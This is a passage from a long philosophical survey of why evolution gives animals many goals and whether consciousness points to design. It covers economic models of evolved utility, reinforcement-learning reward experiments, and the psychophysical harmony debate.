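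Levi and Spohn are concerned with a weaker condition, that an agent's options remain open from its own point of view until it chooses. A deterministic machine can meet this condition. The program that defies the oracle could not learn its own output in advance however much it computed, because any firm prediction would make it do the opposite. If the feeling that our choices are open reflects this limit on self-prediction, an ideal agent that models itself has something that corresponds to the feeling, though it may not have the feeling itself.

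### A self-model without sentience

In *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a post of 27 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a system could model itself and pursue goals effectively without being sentient. His motives were ethical. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers*, a later discussion thread, summarises them as follows. Anyone who makes a new kind of person has to make sure that it leads a life worth living. It would be simpler to make something that was definitely not a person, but this requires knowing how to tell the difference. Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might model human beings in such detail that the models were themselves people, trapped inside it.

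The work on ideal agents gives his claim some support. The self-model in Self-AIXI is a set of weights on possible policies, and the embedded agents treat their own acts as one more sequence to predict. These are the same kind of calculations the forager applied to berries. If predicting the taste of a berry does not require experience, it is hard to see why predicting one's own next move by the same method should.

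Some theories of consciousness deny this, because they hold that it matters what a system represents. On Rosenthal's account, for example, a system that represented its own states in the right way would have conscious states. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, that this model is why we take ourselves to be aware, and that we use the same kind of model to understand other people. Meulemans and colleagues cite him when they point out that their agents can use what they know of themselves to predict others. If either theory is right, a system that modelled itself in certain ways would be conscious, and the need to deal with similar agents might be one reason for being conscious. This is close to the possibility that Pruss thought would be really interesting, that prediction is what made consciousness useful.

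The mathematics cannot show whether Yudkowsky or these theories are right, because it specifies which probabilities a self-model must contain but not the mechanism that produces them, and the theories differ on which mechanisms would be conscious. The proofs also do not provide the test Yudkowsky wanted, one that could establish that a system is not a person. Hutter thinks it unclear whether anyone can ever say anything rigorous about the consciousness of AIXI, and he leaves the question to philosophers of mind.

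## 2001 to today: why natural selection gives animals many goals

Pruss asked why unguided evolution did not give us a utility function that simply maximises reproductive potential. People want food, warmth, sex and the respect of their neighbours, and many want few children or none. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) points out that people had fewer children when incomes rose in modern times.

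Angra Mainyu gave a historical answer in a comment on Pruss's post. Evolution began with single cells, which have no brain. Multicellular animals probably came from colonies of cells, and by the time brains appeared, different parts of the body already had different jobs and competing tendencies. Mutations then altered these tendencies through "minor hacks". Angra Mainyu asked for even a rough account of how evolution could get from single cells to a perfect Bayesian agent, and added that such an agent, with reproduction as its goal, would itself indicate design. Pruss replied about consciousness but did not propose a route.

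Natural selection favours a change only if it immediately helps the animals that have it. A slightly stronger appetite can do this, but a faint wish for descendants does nothing for an animal that doesn't know what leads to descendants.

This explains why animals began with many goals, but not why animals with large brains kept them. Once our ancestors could foresee the consequences of eating, they could have treated food as only a means to having children. Since 2001, several economists have argued that an animal with imperfect knowledge does better with many goals, even if selection could give it any utility function.

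### Tastes instead of instructions

In 2001 the economist Arthur Robson asked why natural selection would give individuals utility functions rather than a fixed response to every situation. His answer, restated in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025), is that fixed responses work only in situations that stay the same for many generations. Suppose the best berries grow in the east valley for one decade and in the west valley for the next. Selection is too slow to switch the direction an animal inherits every decade, but a gene for liking berries stays useful as long as the animal can find out where they are.

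Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm, and the animal to a manager who knows more about the daily business. In their model, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. The mix of foods determines how fast it reproduces. If the chances of finding each food in each place never changed, selection could fix the whole routine. If the chances change too fast for that but the animal can observe them, the best design is an animal that decides for itself where to look, guided by a utility function that ranks diets by their effect on reproduction.

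The comparison has limits, since natural selection has no knowledge or plans. A taste for fat carries information only in the sense that ancestors who had it left more descendants.

### Too few offspring to learn from

One reason for an animal to value food instead of offspring is that it has too few offspring to learn from. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random after a tie. A produces more with probability 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the animal picks A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and the worse option, B, with probability 1/3.

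Animals that inherit a liking for A always choose it and average 5/3 offspring. Those that experiment average 14/9 once they have settled. If both kinds started in equal numbers, this small difference would make the first outnumber the second by about four to one after 20 generations.

Animals eat much more often than they reproduce, so an animal that values food has far more experience to learn from. Suppose one site has food on two visits out of three and another on one visit out of three. After 25 visits to each, fewer than one animal in a hundred would prefer the worse site. In Robson's 2001 model, an animal faces two gambles with unknown probabilities. Its inherited utilities determine how good each outcome is, and it learns the probabilities from experience.

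A perfect Bayesian agent could value only offspring and still learn from its meals, if its prior correctly linked food to survival and survival to offspring. It would use each meal to update its estimate of how likely it is to reproduce. Having few offspring to learn from is a problem only for an animal that lacks such a prior.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) use this lack of understanding to explain why animals have many goals. They show that, as Pruss expected, a utility function that counts only descendants is strictly better than one that also values eating or sex if the agent fully understands how the world works. But they think selection cannot easily produce that understanding. Mutations can readily strengthen a sexual urge, but they can far less easily build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads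 to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the chance varies with the partner's age and health.

In their model, an animal accepts or refuses an option such as a meal. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It receives a signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is less reliable than the other. Survival has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of y in itself, so the animal eats when

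y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

The best y makes the animal indifferent exactly when a perfect Bayesian who knew only the difference between the two estimates would be indifferent. If the animal's errors cancel out in such close cases, the best y is zero and the animal needs no taste for food.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal judges p correctly. Its chance of surviving without the meal is always 1/3, but its estimate of that chance is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best y is then 1/3. We can calculate how often different animals survive from these assumptions.

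| Animal | Eats when | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No taste for food | p is above its estimate of q | 50.0% |
| Taste for food of 1/3 | p + 1/3 is above its estimate of q | 52.5% |
| Perfect Bayesian | p is above 1/3 | 55.6% |

The taste for food recovers a little under half of what the animal loses by treating the noise as information. A perfect Bayesian ignores the noise, so it doesn't need a taste for food.

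The strength of a taste therefore reflects the mistakes the animal would otherwise make in close cases, not how good something is for it. An animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. Where an animal's own judgement is almost worthless, the urge should be nearly irresistible. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that people cannot go more than a few seconds without blinking.

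They explain temptation in a similar way. An early hunter may have been a good judge of whether a hunt was dangerous but a poor judge of whether a famine was coming, so he would often be right to skip a hunt but wrong to leave meat uneaten. A stronger liking for meat would make him eat what he had, but it would also send him on reckless hunts. Discomfort at the sight of uneaten meat would make him eat it without sending him on those hunts, because he feels it only when meat is in front of him. The same discomfort makes people put the cashews away before dinner. They would rather not see the nuts, but once the nuts are on the table, they would rather eat them than look at them.

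The model assumes that an animal uses one rule for all its signals. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic, but they only need it to stand for the fact that no brain can tailor its reasoning to every situation. Rayo and Robson manage without the assumption. Their animal reasons correctly from what it observes, such as where the prey is today, but it doesn't know what its ancestors' survival has established, such as the value of fatty food. They prove that, under certain conditions, the animal will make the best choice given both kinds of information if it maximises

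U = offspring + α

where α is an extra reward that depends on the act and on the ancestral information. The conditions are roughly that better circumstances make more of every activity worthwhile, and that the activities do not get in one another's way. An animal with this utility function will give up some offspring, by its own estimate, for more food. If it already had the ancestral information, offspring alone would be enough.

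"A utility function that maximises reproductive potential" can therefore mean either a function that values only reproduction or one that leads an animal to reproduce the most. These are the same for a fully informed agent, but they usually differ for real animals, and selection favours the second.

### A signal with a limited range

The pleasure of a pay rise usually fades, and it fades faster if a colleague gets a bigger one. In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explained both facts by treating happiness as a signal that has a maximum and a minimum, and by assuming that a person cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by too little. Under these limits, the best signal changes sharply around the results a person can expect to achieve and is flat elsewhere.

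Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and it notices differences of 0.1. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 100 berries, the forager can tell two harvests apart only if they differ by at least 10 berries. If this season's bushes yield between 40 and 60, a scale that covers only that range lets it notice a difference of 2. When the bushes improve and yield between 70 and 90, the scale has to move up, and a harvest of 60, once the best possible, now brings no happiness. A neighbour's harvest also shows what the bushes can yield. A forager whose scale moves up when its neighbour does well will judge its own options more finely but enjoy the same harvest less.

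Robson and Robalino describe another version of this idea, which also goes back to Robson's work in 2001. Thresholds divide the possible outcomes into intervals, and the animal sees only which interval an outcome falls in. If two options fall in the same interval, it has to guess. With N thresholds, placed so that outcomes are equally likely to fall in each interval, it picks the worse of two options with probability

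1 / (2(N + 1))

One threshold at the middle of the distribution gives an error rate of 25 per cent, and nine well-placed thresholds reduce it to 5 per cent. But a single threshold that only one outcome in ten exceeds gives an error rate of 41 per cent, little better than guessing. A simple rule moves the thresholds to good positions. Each time an outcome falls between two thresholds, they move slightly closer together, so thresholds become closely spaced where outcomes are common.

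If outcomes keep improving, the thresholds lag behind, and a typical outcome exceeds more of them than it would under stable conditions. Robson and Robalino suggest that this is why people like their incomes to rise. They also cite a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, in which students in Ann Arbor and Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with life, although those in Ann Arbor expected Californians to be more satisfied. Habituation would explain this result, but a simpler explanation is that sunshine never had much effect on satisfaction.

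An agent with unlimited precision would not need to move its scale, so habituation fits Pruss's guess that some of our features make up for our limits. This explanation works only if utilities are real states of the brain, because a mere description of choices has no limited range. Robson and Robalino cite some evidence that they are. In 2014 William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz used two monkeys' choices between gambles and certain rewards to work out the monkeys' utilities for different amounts of juice. When the monkeys received unexpected juice, the firing of their dopamine neurons varied with the amount in much the same way as these utilities. The match suggests that the brain contains something like a utility scale, though it does not by itself show that the firing causes the choices.

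### Thirsty programs and empty boxes

Computer simulations let researchers compare goals directly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave the program a reward to learn from and used a separate score, its fitness, to judge its life as a whole.

In their first experiment, a program moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each time it ate, it stopped being hungry for one step and gained one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but the program could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The positions of the food and water varied between lives, so each program had to learn where they were. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over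 lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was as follows.

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A reward based only on fitness would ignore thirst. Many other reward functions led to higher fitness than the best reward of that kind, and all of these penalised thirst during hunger. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Programs with much larger penalties avoided thirst but did not eat often enough.

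In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe more fully a second experiment with food in two boxes. The program had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger by 0.01 while a box was half open and usually by 0.05 otherwise. Programs with this reward kept opening empty boxes, so they were ready to collect food when it appeared. Programs with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. They also mostly waited beside one box for it to close again, which took ten steps on average, although walking to the other box usually took fewer.

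Neither reward would help an agent that knew how the grid worked and could compute the best plan. If eating were its only goal, it would still drink whenever drinking led to more meals, and it would practise on empty boxes if that helped. An extra reward for drinking could only leave its behaviour unchanged or make it worse. Under suitable conditions, even the simple learning method in these experiments would eventually find the best behaviour for whatever reward it was given. The extra rewards helped because the programs' lives were too short for them to rely on finding it that way.

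*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes earlier results of this sort as "weak mitigation" of limited computational resources. In those earlier experiments, the researchers found the good rewards by trying thousands of them, which no animal could do in its lifetime. Natural selection spreads the search over many lives, but the experiments did not simulate this.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents that are born and die and whose rewards evolve. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. When food was scarcer or moved periodically, the agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, which suggests that selection controls some goals more loosely than others.

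### One scale for many goals

An animal with several goals has to decide between them, and some animals do this without comparing values. Sea slugs eat almost anything, but while they lay eggs they release a hormone that stops them eating, so they do not eat their own eggs. Spurrett (2018) argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that such fixed priorities need few resources but are wasteful. An animal that always put water before food would leave a bush full of berries for a single drop of water.

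The philosopher David Spurrett thinks that animals with many possible actions do better if their brains represent the values of those actions on a common scale. The scale can't be calories, because an animal is sometimes short of water or time instead. In one experiment he cites, rats made orderly choices between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, even when one option combined the two. They probably couldn't have done this without some common measure.

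A common scale makes an animal more like Pruss's agent, but Spurrett doesn't expect to find one complete and consistent utility function in any real brain. Brains register amounts relative to a changing baseline, group options together to save effort, and evaluate them in many places at once, and these evaluations can conflict. An animal might rank foods in fine detail but use a crude rule to decide when to stop feeding and flee. This fits Angra Mainyu's account of how brains evolved.

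### Vromen's objections

Jack Vromen criticises Robson's programme in detail in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He objects, among other things, that Robson assumes utility instead of explaining it. In Robson's 2001 model, an animal alternates between two options, keeps a running total of the difference in utility, and commits to the one that is ahead once the difference is large enough. The animal has utilities from the start, and it also needs a good memory. Vromen thinks a more plausible ancestor would repeat whatever had just satisfied it and otherwise switch. Such an animal might keep switching for ever, so he concludes that Robson has really shown the advantage of greater cognitive powers.

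He is right that memory provides much of the advantage, but the simpler animal also benefits from its signal of satisfaction. If one option satisfies it two times in three and the other only once in three, it will spend two thirds of its time on the better option, compared with half if it chose at random. Such a signal could therefore have been useful long before animals could keep running totals, although this does not explain how the first one arose.

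Vromen also objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with automata whose genes dictated every choice. This is a serious problem for Robson's account as history, but less of a problem for Samuelson and Swinkels, whose argument requires only that some animals liked food a little more than others.

Finally, he doubts that genes fix our utilities without constraining how we learn. Evolutionary psychologists, among others, hold that inherited biases also shape what we learn and how we decide. If so, an inherited readiness to believe that snakes are dangerous could have the same effect as an inherited dislike of snakes. The models explain why an animal's behaviour should reflect its ancestors' experience, but not always why this should require an extra goal.

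### Whether rewards have to feel good

In all these models a reward is a number that affects what an animal does or learns. Robson suggests that the brain encodes outcomes as intensities of pleasure, but the mathematics would be the same if the signal were unfelt. Robson and Robalino call the link with pleasure more tentative than the claim that utility is real activity in the brain. They cite evidence that eating releases the brain's own opioids, which many researchers connect with pleasure. But both unappetising and tasty meals released them, so the release may not be a good measure of how much people enjoyed their food.

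Spurrett describes preferences as states that are "not paradigmatically conscious", and he takes the fact that bees, crabs and cockroaches learn from rewards as evidence that they have preferences. Others think felt pleasantness is the common scale on which an animal compares its goals. The need for a common scale doesn't establish that the scale is felt, since a thermostat with several sensors could also combine their readings into one number.

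The simulations partly answer Pruss's doubt that unguided evolution would lead us to value contemplation as a highest good. Programs that gained from opening empty boxes had a reward for something close to curiosity, and people could have come to value understanding for its own sake in a similar way. That would not make contemplation the highest good, and selection could favour curiosity for the same reasons in a creature that felt nothing when its curiosity was satisfied.

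## 2015 to today: whether consciousness points to design

Pruss thinks that consciousness points to a utility function that unguided evolution would be unlikely to produce, perhaps one in which contemplation is a highest good. He doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it seems to be that consciousness is useless as a means, so if we have it for a reason, it must be part of an end.

Suppose a forager's utility function assigns 50 to an hour spent consciously contemplating the stars. A forager without consciousness could chart every star and still not gain that utility, so an agent with this utility function needs consciousness. But contemplating the stars provides no food, so natural selection would tend to remove a preference for it. Pruss adds that our everyday consciousness, and even that of animals, mirrors this contemplation.

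The commenter Heath White had never considered that contemplation might be what makes consciousness matter, but he saw a difficulty if we are supposed to be imitating God. The traditional God has no sense organs and does not think in steps, so God is arguably not conscious in either of the senses White distinguished.

The proposal also leaves much of conscious life unexplained. Toothache and boredom do not look like mirrors of contemplation, and Pruss does not say how they could be. More importantly, a feature that does nothing for reproduction may be a by-product rather than something that serves another end. In the comments, Pruss gave a second argument that, if it worked, would rule out by-products as well.

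### From a spam filter to us

The argument starts from the spaceship-building system described earlier. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. A Bayesian system could do science and build spaceships better than we do, and still be just a spam filter with more memory, speed, inputs and outputs.
2. Such a system would not be conscious, unless a supernatural being made it so.
3. If we replaced its exact calculations with heuristics and checks on those heuristics, it would need less memory and speed, and would work much as we do.
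4. Making the system cheaper to run in this way would not make it conscious.
5. So a system that works as we do would probably not be conscious either, unless something supernatural made it so.

We are conscious, so if the argument is sound, our need to save memory and speed cannot explain why.

The first premise describes a system that could not exist, because its database would not fit in the observable universe. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the system, though it does not make the premise false. Angra Mainyu could not imagine how a very simple algorithm would build spaceships.

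The second premise depends entirely on such an intuition, and Angra Mainyu did not share it. Before judging whether the system was conscious, Angra Mainyu wanted to know whether it designed its ships itself, adapted to asteroids or responded to spoken commands. Calling the system "just a spam filter with more memory" also does not show that it lacks consciousness. One could equally describe a human brain as a worm's nervous system with more cells and connections, and even if worms feel nothing, it does not follow that we feel nothing. Pruss might accept that a brain by itself is not conscious, but he would then be assuming what the argument is supposed to show.

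A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by their causal roles, can reject the fourth premise. Consciousness may then depend on how a system is organised and not on how well it performs. According to global workspace theories, for example, information becomes conscious when it passes through a limited-capacity stage that makes it available to the rest of the mind. The exact system revises its whole database at once and does not need such a stage, but a system that uses less computation may need one. Simplifying the system could therefore add the stage that, on these theories, makes information conscious.

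This reply shows that the fourth premise needs support, but it does not explain why a limited stage should come with experience. Another commenter, entirelyuseless, remarked that even if the way we work makes consciousness necessary, we still have to explain why. So Pruss has not refuted the theory that consciousness compensates for our limits, but its defenders still have to give that explanation.

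### What a soul would do

Angra Mainyu asked what a soul does if a body without one would behave the same way. Pruss follows Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, for whom a soul is the form of a living thing. On his preferred version of this view, an electron that becomes part of a dog loses its own form, and the dog's form becomes responsible for what the electron does. Without a form there would be no dog, only a heap of particles with no thoughts or purposes.

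He first suggested that such a heap might behave just like a person. When Angra Mainyu objected that our free choices would then have to match the heap's movements by an enormous coincidence, he replied that he had "conceded too much to the materialist". He agreed that an exact match was unlikely and said he did not know how human the heap would look.

This second concession weakens Pruss's original puzzle. If creatures with souls behave differently from heaps, they may survive better, and selection could favour them. Pruss could reply that selection cannot create souls, but he could no longer argue that consciousness is surprising because it makes no difference to behaviour.

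He leaves open the possibility that it makes no difference in other animals. He even finds it somewhat plausible that God prevents pointless suffering by removing the feeling of pain from animals without changing their behaviour. Angra Mainyu answered that most of what we believe about animals would then be false, since no dog would ever bark because it was angry. He added that the first generation of humans would have had mothers whose love had no effect on how they looked after their children.

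Angra Mainyu also argued that someone could take the existence of consciousness as evidence for God without disputing anything biologists believe about evolution, because the evidence would lie in the laws that connect brains with experience. Later writers have developed this point, though not in response to this exchange.

### Psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett make an argument of this kind in *Psychophysical Harmony* (2022). They first assume that experience is something over and above the physical world, that laws of nature connect the two, and that physical causes are enough to explain everything our bodies do. They later argue that they can drop these assumptions.

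The argument starts from the claim that our experiences suit our behaviour remarkably well. A burn puts the brain into a state that makes us pull away, and the laws linking brain states to experiences pair that state with pain, which gives us a reason to pull away. A ball in front of us puts the brain into a state that makes us shape our hands to catch something round, and the laws pair that state with the experience of something round, which gives us a reason to believe a round thing is there. The philosopher Adam Pautz calls this normative harmony.

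The laws linking bodies to experience could conceivably have swapped pleasure and pain. We would then recoil from fires that felt wonderful and eat meals that felt agonising, and Cutter and Crummett point out that we would happily inflict pain on the people we love. Natural selection would not have prevented this, since everyone's body would behave as it does now. William James's argument from pleasure and pain relied on an unstated law that pain repels, and Cutter and Crummett ask why that law holds.

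They describe a second kind, semantic harmony, which is a match between experiences and what we say about them. Most people would say that seeing red is more like seeing orange than seeing green, and they are right. But if physical causes fully explain why they say this, they would have said it even under laws that made it false.

Cutter and Crummett argue that a common cause in the brain would not explain the match. They compare two machines that make noises and print words. The first always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD", and a shared mechanism could easily explain these pairings. The second makes a high-pitched sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A shared mechanism would explain why each noise regularly comes with its word, but not why it fits the word's meaning.

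They consider whether pain might be bad only because it makes us avoid things. If so, whatever we avoided would count as bad, and the match between pain's badness and our avoidance of it would be no coincidence. They reply by imagining a disembodied mind whose experience is exactly like that of someone under torture. It has no behaviour, yet its experience is surely still bad. This is persuasive about pain, though it depends on whether we can make sense of agony in a mind with no connection to a body.

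### Comparing the probabilities

Cutter and Crummett think that harmony is very improbable if nothing designed the laws, because most of the laws we can conceive of would be disharmonious. The simplest laws might well be among these, such as one that gave every physical state the same experience of a buzzing noise. A good God, on the other hand, would have a reason to choose harmonious laws, since they allow creatures to understand the world and act for reasons. They express the comparison in terms of odds:

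P(theism | harmony) / P(atheism | harmony) = [P(harmony | theism) / P(harmony | atheism)] × [P(theism) / P(atheism)]

They use "atheism" here to mean the view that the universe has no purpose of any kind. In their example, atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism, and harmony is 50 times as likely under theism as under atheism. Taking harmony into account, the odds of theism to atheism are 50 × 1/10 = 5, so theism becomes five times as probable as atheism. They consider 50 very conservative.

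Harmony can be strong evidence for God even if it is unlikely on theism, as long as it is much more likely on theism than on atheism. If the stars spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega", that would be strong evidence for God, even though nobody would have predicted that particular message.

The figure of 50 depends on how many separate laws there are. If each experience has its own law, only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of laws are harmonious. But if a single law covers every experience and its only alternative was the reverse, as in the reply to James, harmony has a probability of one half without a designer, and a designer could at most double that. Cutter and Crummett remain neutral on how complex the laws are, so they have to say that even a simple harmonious law would be one of a great many conceivable laws. This claim is hard to assess because nobody knows how to assign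 probabilities to all of those laws.

The argument resembles the better-known fine-tuning argument, which starts from the claim that life would be impossible if certain physical constants were slightly different. A common reply is that there may be many universes with different constants, and we could only find ourselves in one that allows life. Cutter and Crummett argue that this reply does not work against the argument from harmony. People whose pleasures and pains were swapped could still observe their universe, so the existence of many random universes would give us no reason to expect to be in a harmonious one.

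One can also argue from harmony to God without these probabilities. In a book on free will, the philosopher László Bernáth weighs the costs and benefits of the alternatives and concludes that God is the best explanation. Békefi (2025), in *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments*, replies that the argument is no less plausible if it leaves out free will, and asks how such weighing fits with Bernáth's broader, anti-Bayesian theory of knowledge.

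### If pain is what pain does

Identity theorists and functionalists deny that any law pairs pain with avoidance. A functionalist may say that pain is the state that makes us avoid damage, so neither could have occurred without the other. Cutter and Crummett reply that functionalism, as a general theory, implies only that pain is some functional state. Before looking at the evidence, we could not have known that pain would be the state that makes us avoid things, so functionalism does not make harmony any more probable.

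They compare the situation to visiting an island covered in boulders and finding them arranged in a neat circle. Even if you had been fairly sure that nobody could move such heavy stones, you should conclude that someone did. Likewise, someone who is fairly confident of functionalism, and so thinks that God could not have chosen what pain is, should become less confident after noticing how well pain fits its role.

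The size of the reduction depends on the starting figures. In the earlier example, atheism is ten times as probable as theism, and a God able to choose the pairings makes harmony 50 times as likely. If functionalism is true, God cannot choose the pairings, so harmony is no more likely with God than without.

| Probability of functionalism if God exists | How many times likelier theism makes harmony | Probability of theism afterwards |
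|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 83% |
| 50% | 25.5 | 72% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 37% |
| 99% | 1.5 | 13% |

Theism started at about 9 per cent, so a convinced functionalist has little reason to change their view. But if we replace 50 with 5,000, even someone 99 per cent sure of functionalism should conclude that theism is about five times as probable as atheism.

All these figures depend on the assumption that we can coherently imagine pain without its usual role. Some philosophers deny this because they think avoidance is part of what the word "pain" means. Cutter and Crummett set this view aside in a footnote, saying that most physicalists now reject it, but it affects the result far more than ordinary functionalism does. Suppose an atheist gives the view a probability of 10 per cent. If it is true, harmony is guaranteed, so the probability of harmony without God is at least 0.1. No probability is greater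 than 1, so harmony can be at most ten times as likely with God, however rare harmonious laws are. Someone who started at ten to one against theism would finish at even odds at best.

The philosopher Philip Goff thinks that anyone who can conceive of zombies must also be able to conceive of creatures with pleasure and pain swapped. He therefore doesn't side with Daniel Dennett, who saw no sense in separating feeling from behaviour. Goff admits that the swapped creatures seem nonsensical, and writes in Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* that this may tempt us to agree with Dennett.

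Others hold that experience affects behaviour and that its nature makes those effects fitting. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that if pain has any power at all, it must be the power to make us try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett find this plausible for pain's effects on other mental states, such as trying, but not for its effects on matter. They argue that there is no contradiction in a pain whose only direct effect is to put out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch's view therefore leaves a gap between trying to escape and moving one's legs, though a smaller one than the gap between pain and any behaviour at all.

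### What a designer would want

Pautz has no good explanation of normative harmony, but he is not persuaded that God explains it. He asks why we should not equally believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much of it there is on Earth, or one who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a love of cheese is arbitrary, whereas a God who knows everything would know what there is reason to do and would plausibly be moved to do it.

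The argument became popular online among defenders of Christianity. In 2023 the philosophy blog *Naturalism Next* published *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*. Two of the blog's writers, Truth Teller and Montesinos, later defended the critique against a writer named Adelstein, whom they accused of calling claims plausible or obvious without arguing for them.

A serious difficulty for the argument is that it needs the hypothesis of a designer to predict harmony, and the hypothesis does so only because it assumes a God whose mind is already harmonious. This God judges that something is good, wants it and brings it about. We can conceive of a being that knows what is good and wants the opposite, or whose wishes bring about their opposite. If such beings count as possibilities in the way that disharmonious laws do, the hypothesis of a harmonious God is itself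 very specific and should start with a low probability. If instead it is natural for a mind's judgements, wishes and acts to fit together, an atheist can ask why this should be less natural in us. A theist can answer that our case involves a match between mind and brain, and that God has no brain. But God's wishes would still need to have the right effects on matter.

A good designer also might not always want harmony. In the theory that Pruss found somewhat plausible, God, out of kindness, makes animals feel nothing even when they behave as if they were in pain. That would be a clear case of disharmony. If God might have a good reason to separate pain from behaviour in billions of animals, we cannot be very confident that God would keep them together in humans.

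### Goff's rational matter

Goff agrees that evolution cannot explain harmony, but thinks that God is "a bit of an overreaction". In *Why?*, Goff (2023) argues that the universe is directed towards goals such as intelligent life but is not the work of the traditional God. He considers several possible explanations, including that we live in a computer simulation and that the universe is a conscious mind.

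Goff approaches Pruss's question in two steps. The first, Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*, also from 2023, argues that if physics alone settles what our bodies do, it is a mystery why consciousness evolved, since an unconscious mechanism could have produced any useful behaviour. Goff therefore suggests that conscious organisms behave in ways that physics alone could not produce, and that this helps them survive. Scientists could test this suggestion. If he is right, some brain processes should do things that nobody could predict, even in principle, from the chemistry and physics of their parts. Goff thinks we know too little about how cells carry out the brain's larger functions to rule this out, but he does not cite any such process.

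The second step is to explain why conscious creatures respond sensibly to what they feel. Goff's answer is pan-agentialism, which Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024) describes as the view that agency begins in the most basic parts of the physical world. It is a form of panpsychism, the view that even the basic constituents of matter have some simple experience. In a debate with Crummett, reported by Premier Unbelievable, Goff said that if matter is inherently disposed to respond rationally to its experience, natural selection can explain the rest. An animal that acts sensibly on whatever it feels and believes is more likely to survive if its feelings and beliefs fit its circumstances, so selection will favour brains that produce fitting ones.

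This would close the gap in James's argument, but it assumes harmony at the level of particles. Crummett replied that the theory might still involve enough lucky coincidences to be some evidence for God. He also raised the combination problem of how the tiny minds of particles could add up to one human mind. Mapping Ignorance adds that panpsychists cannot easily explain why a colour and a smell feel so different if both are made of the same basic elements of consciousness. Goff acknowledged that he does not yet have a complete explanation.

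Goff has also proposed laws that work from the future to the present, so that what happens now depends partly on the need to reach some goal, such as a match between consciousness and behaviour. Bradford Saad had earlier suggested a law by which an experience causes whatever physical state is the most fitting response to it. Cutter and Crummett have no serious objection to Saad's law, because their main target is the view that the universe has no purpose, and his law would mean that it has one. Their argument is therefore much better evidence for some sort of purpose in nature than for God. But it is hard to see how a basic law that produces the match between consciousness and behaviour explains that match any better than the functionalist claim that pain just is what makes us avoid harm.

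Harmony concerns which experiences we have, whereas Pruss asked why we have any. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises a question closer to Pruss's, which is why the laws connecting matter and experience apply to anything that exists. If those laws had attached experience only to physical states that never occur, nobody would have felt anything. Panpsychists who hold that all matter has experience can answer this fairly easily, but they would still have to explain why human brains form single minds.

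Goff rejected God mainly because of the amount of suffering in the world, but he has since moved closer to religion. Buckareff and Goff (2026), in *Editorial introduction*, present a special issue of *Religious Studies* in which Goff offers a pantheistic explanation of fine-tuning, which identifies God with the universe. In the same issue, Sam Coleman argues that if panpsychism is true, systems inside a human body are also conscious subjects, and their welfare may matter morally. There could then be far more suffering than we realise, which would make the problem of evil worse for any pantheist or traditional believer who accepts panpsychism.

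## 2022 to 2026: experience as the source of an animal's own values

Pruss suspected that consciousness is part of what we value, and he doubted that unguided evolution would have given us such values. Some psychologists and neuroscientists now defend a view close to his about what we value, but they don't share his doubt about evolution. They argue that feelings began as signals that helped animals survive, and that animals later came to want some of those feelings for their own sake.

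In *Consciousness matters*, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) argue that experience has intrinsic value, meaning that we want it for its own sake, unlike money, which we want for what it buys. For example, two wines may contain the same number of calories, yet you like only one and choose that one. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry conclude that experience has a function, because things that have value usually guide behaviour.

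### The offer to become a zombie

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which you are offered a reward to become a zombie. You would go on living exactly as you do now, but without feeling anything. They think most people would refuse, unless accepting could save someone they loved or cure cancer. They also think most people would prefer a moderately unpleasant life to one without any experience.

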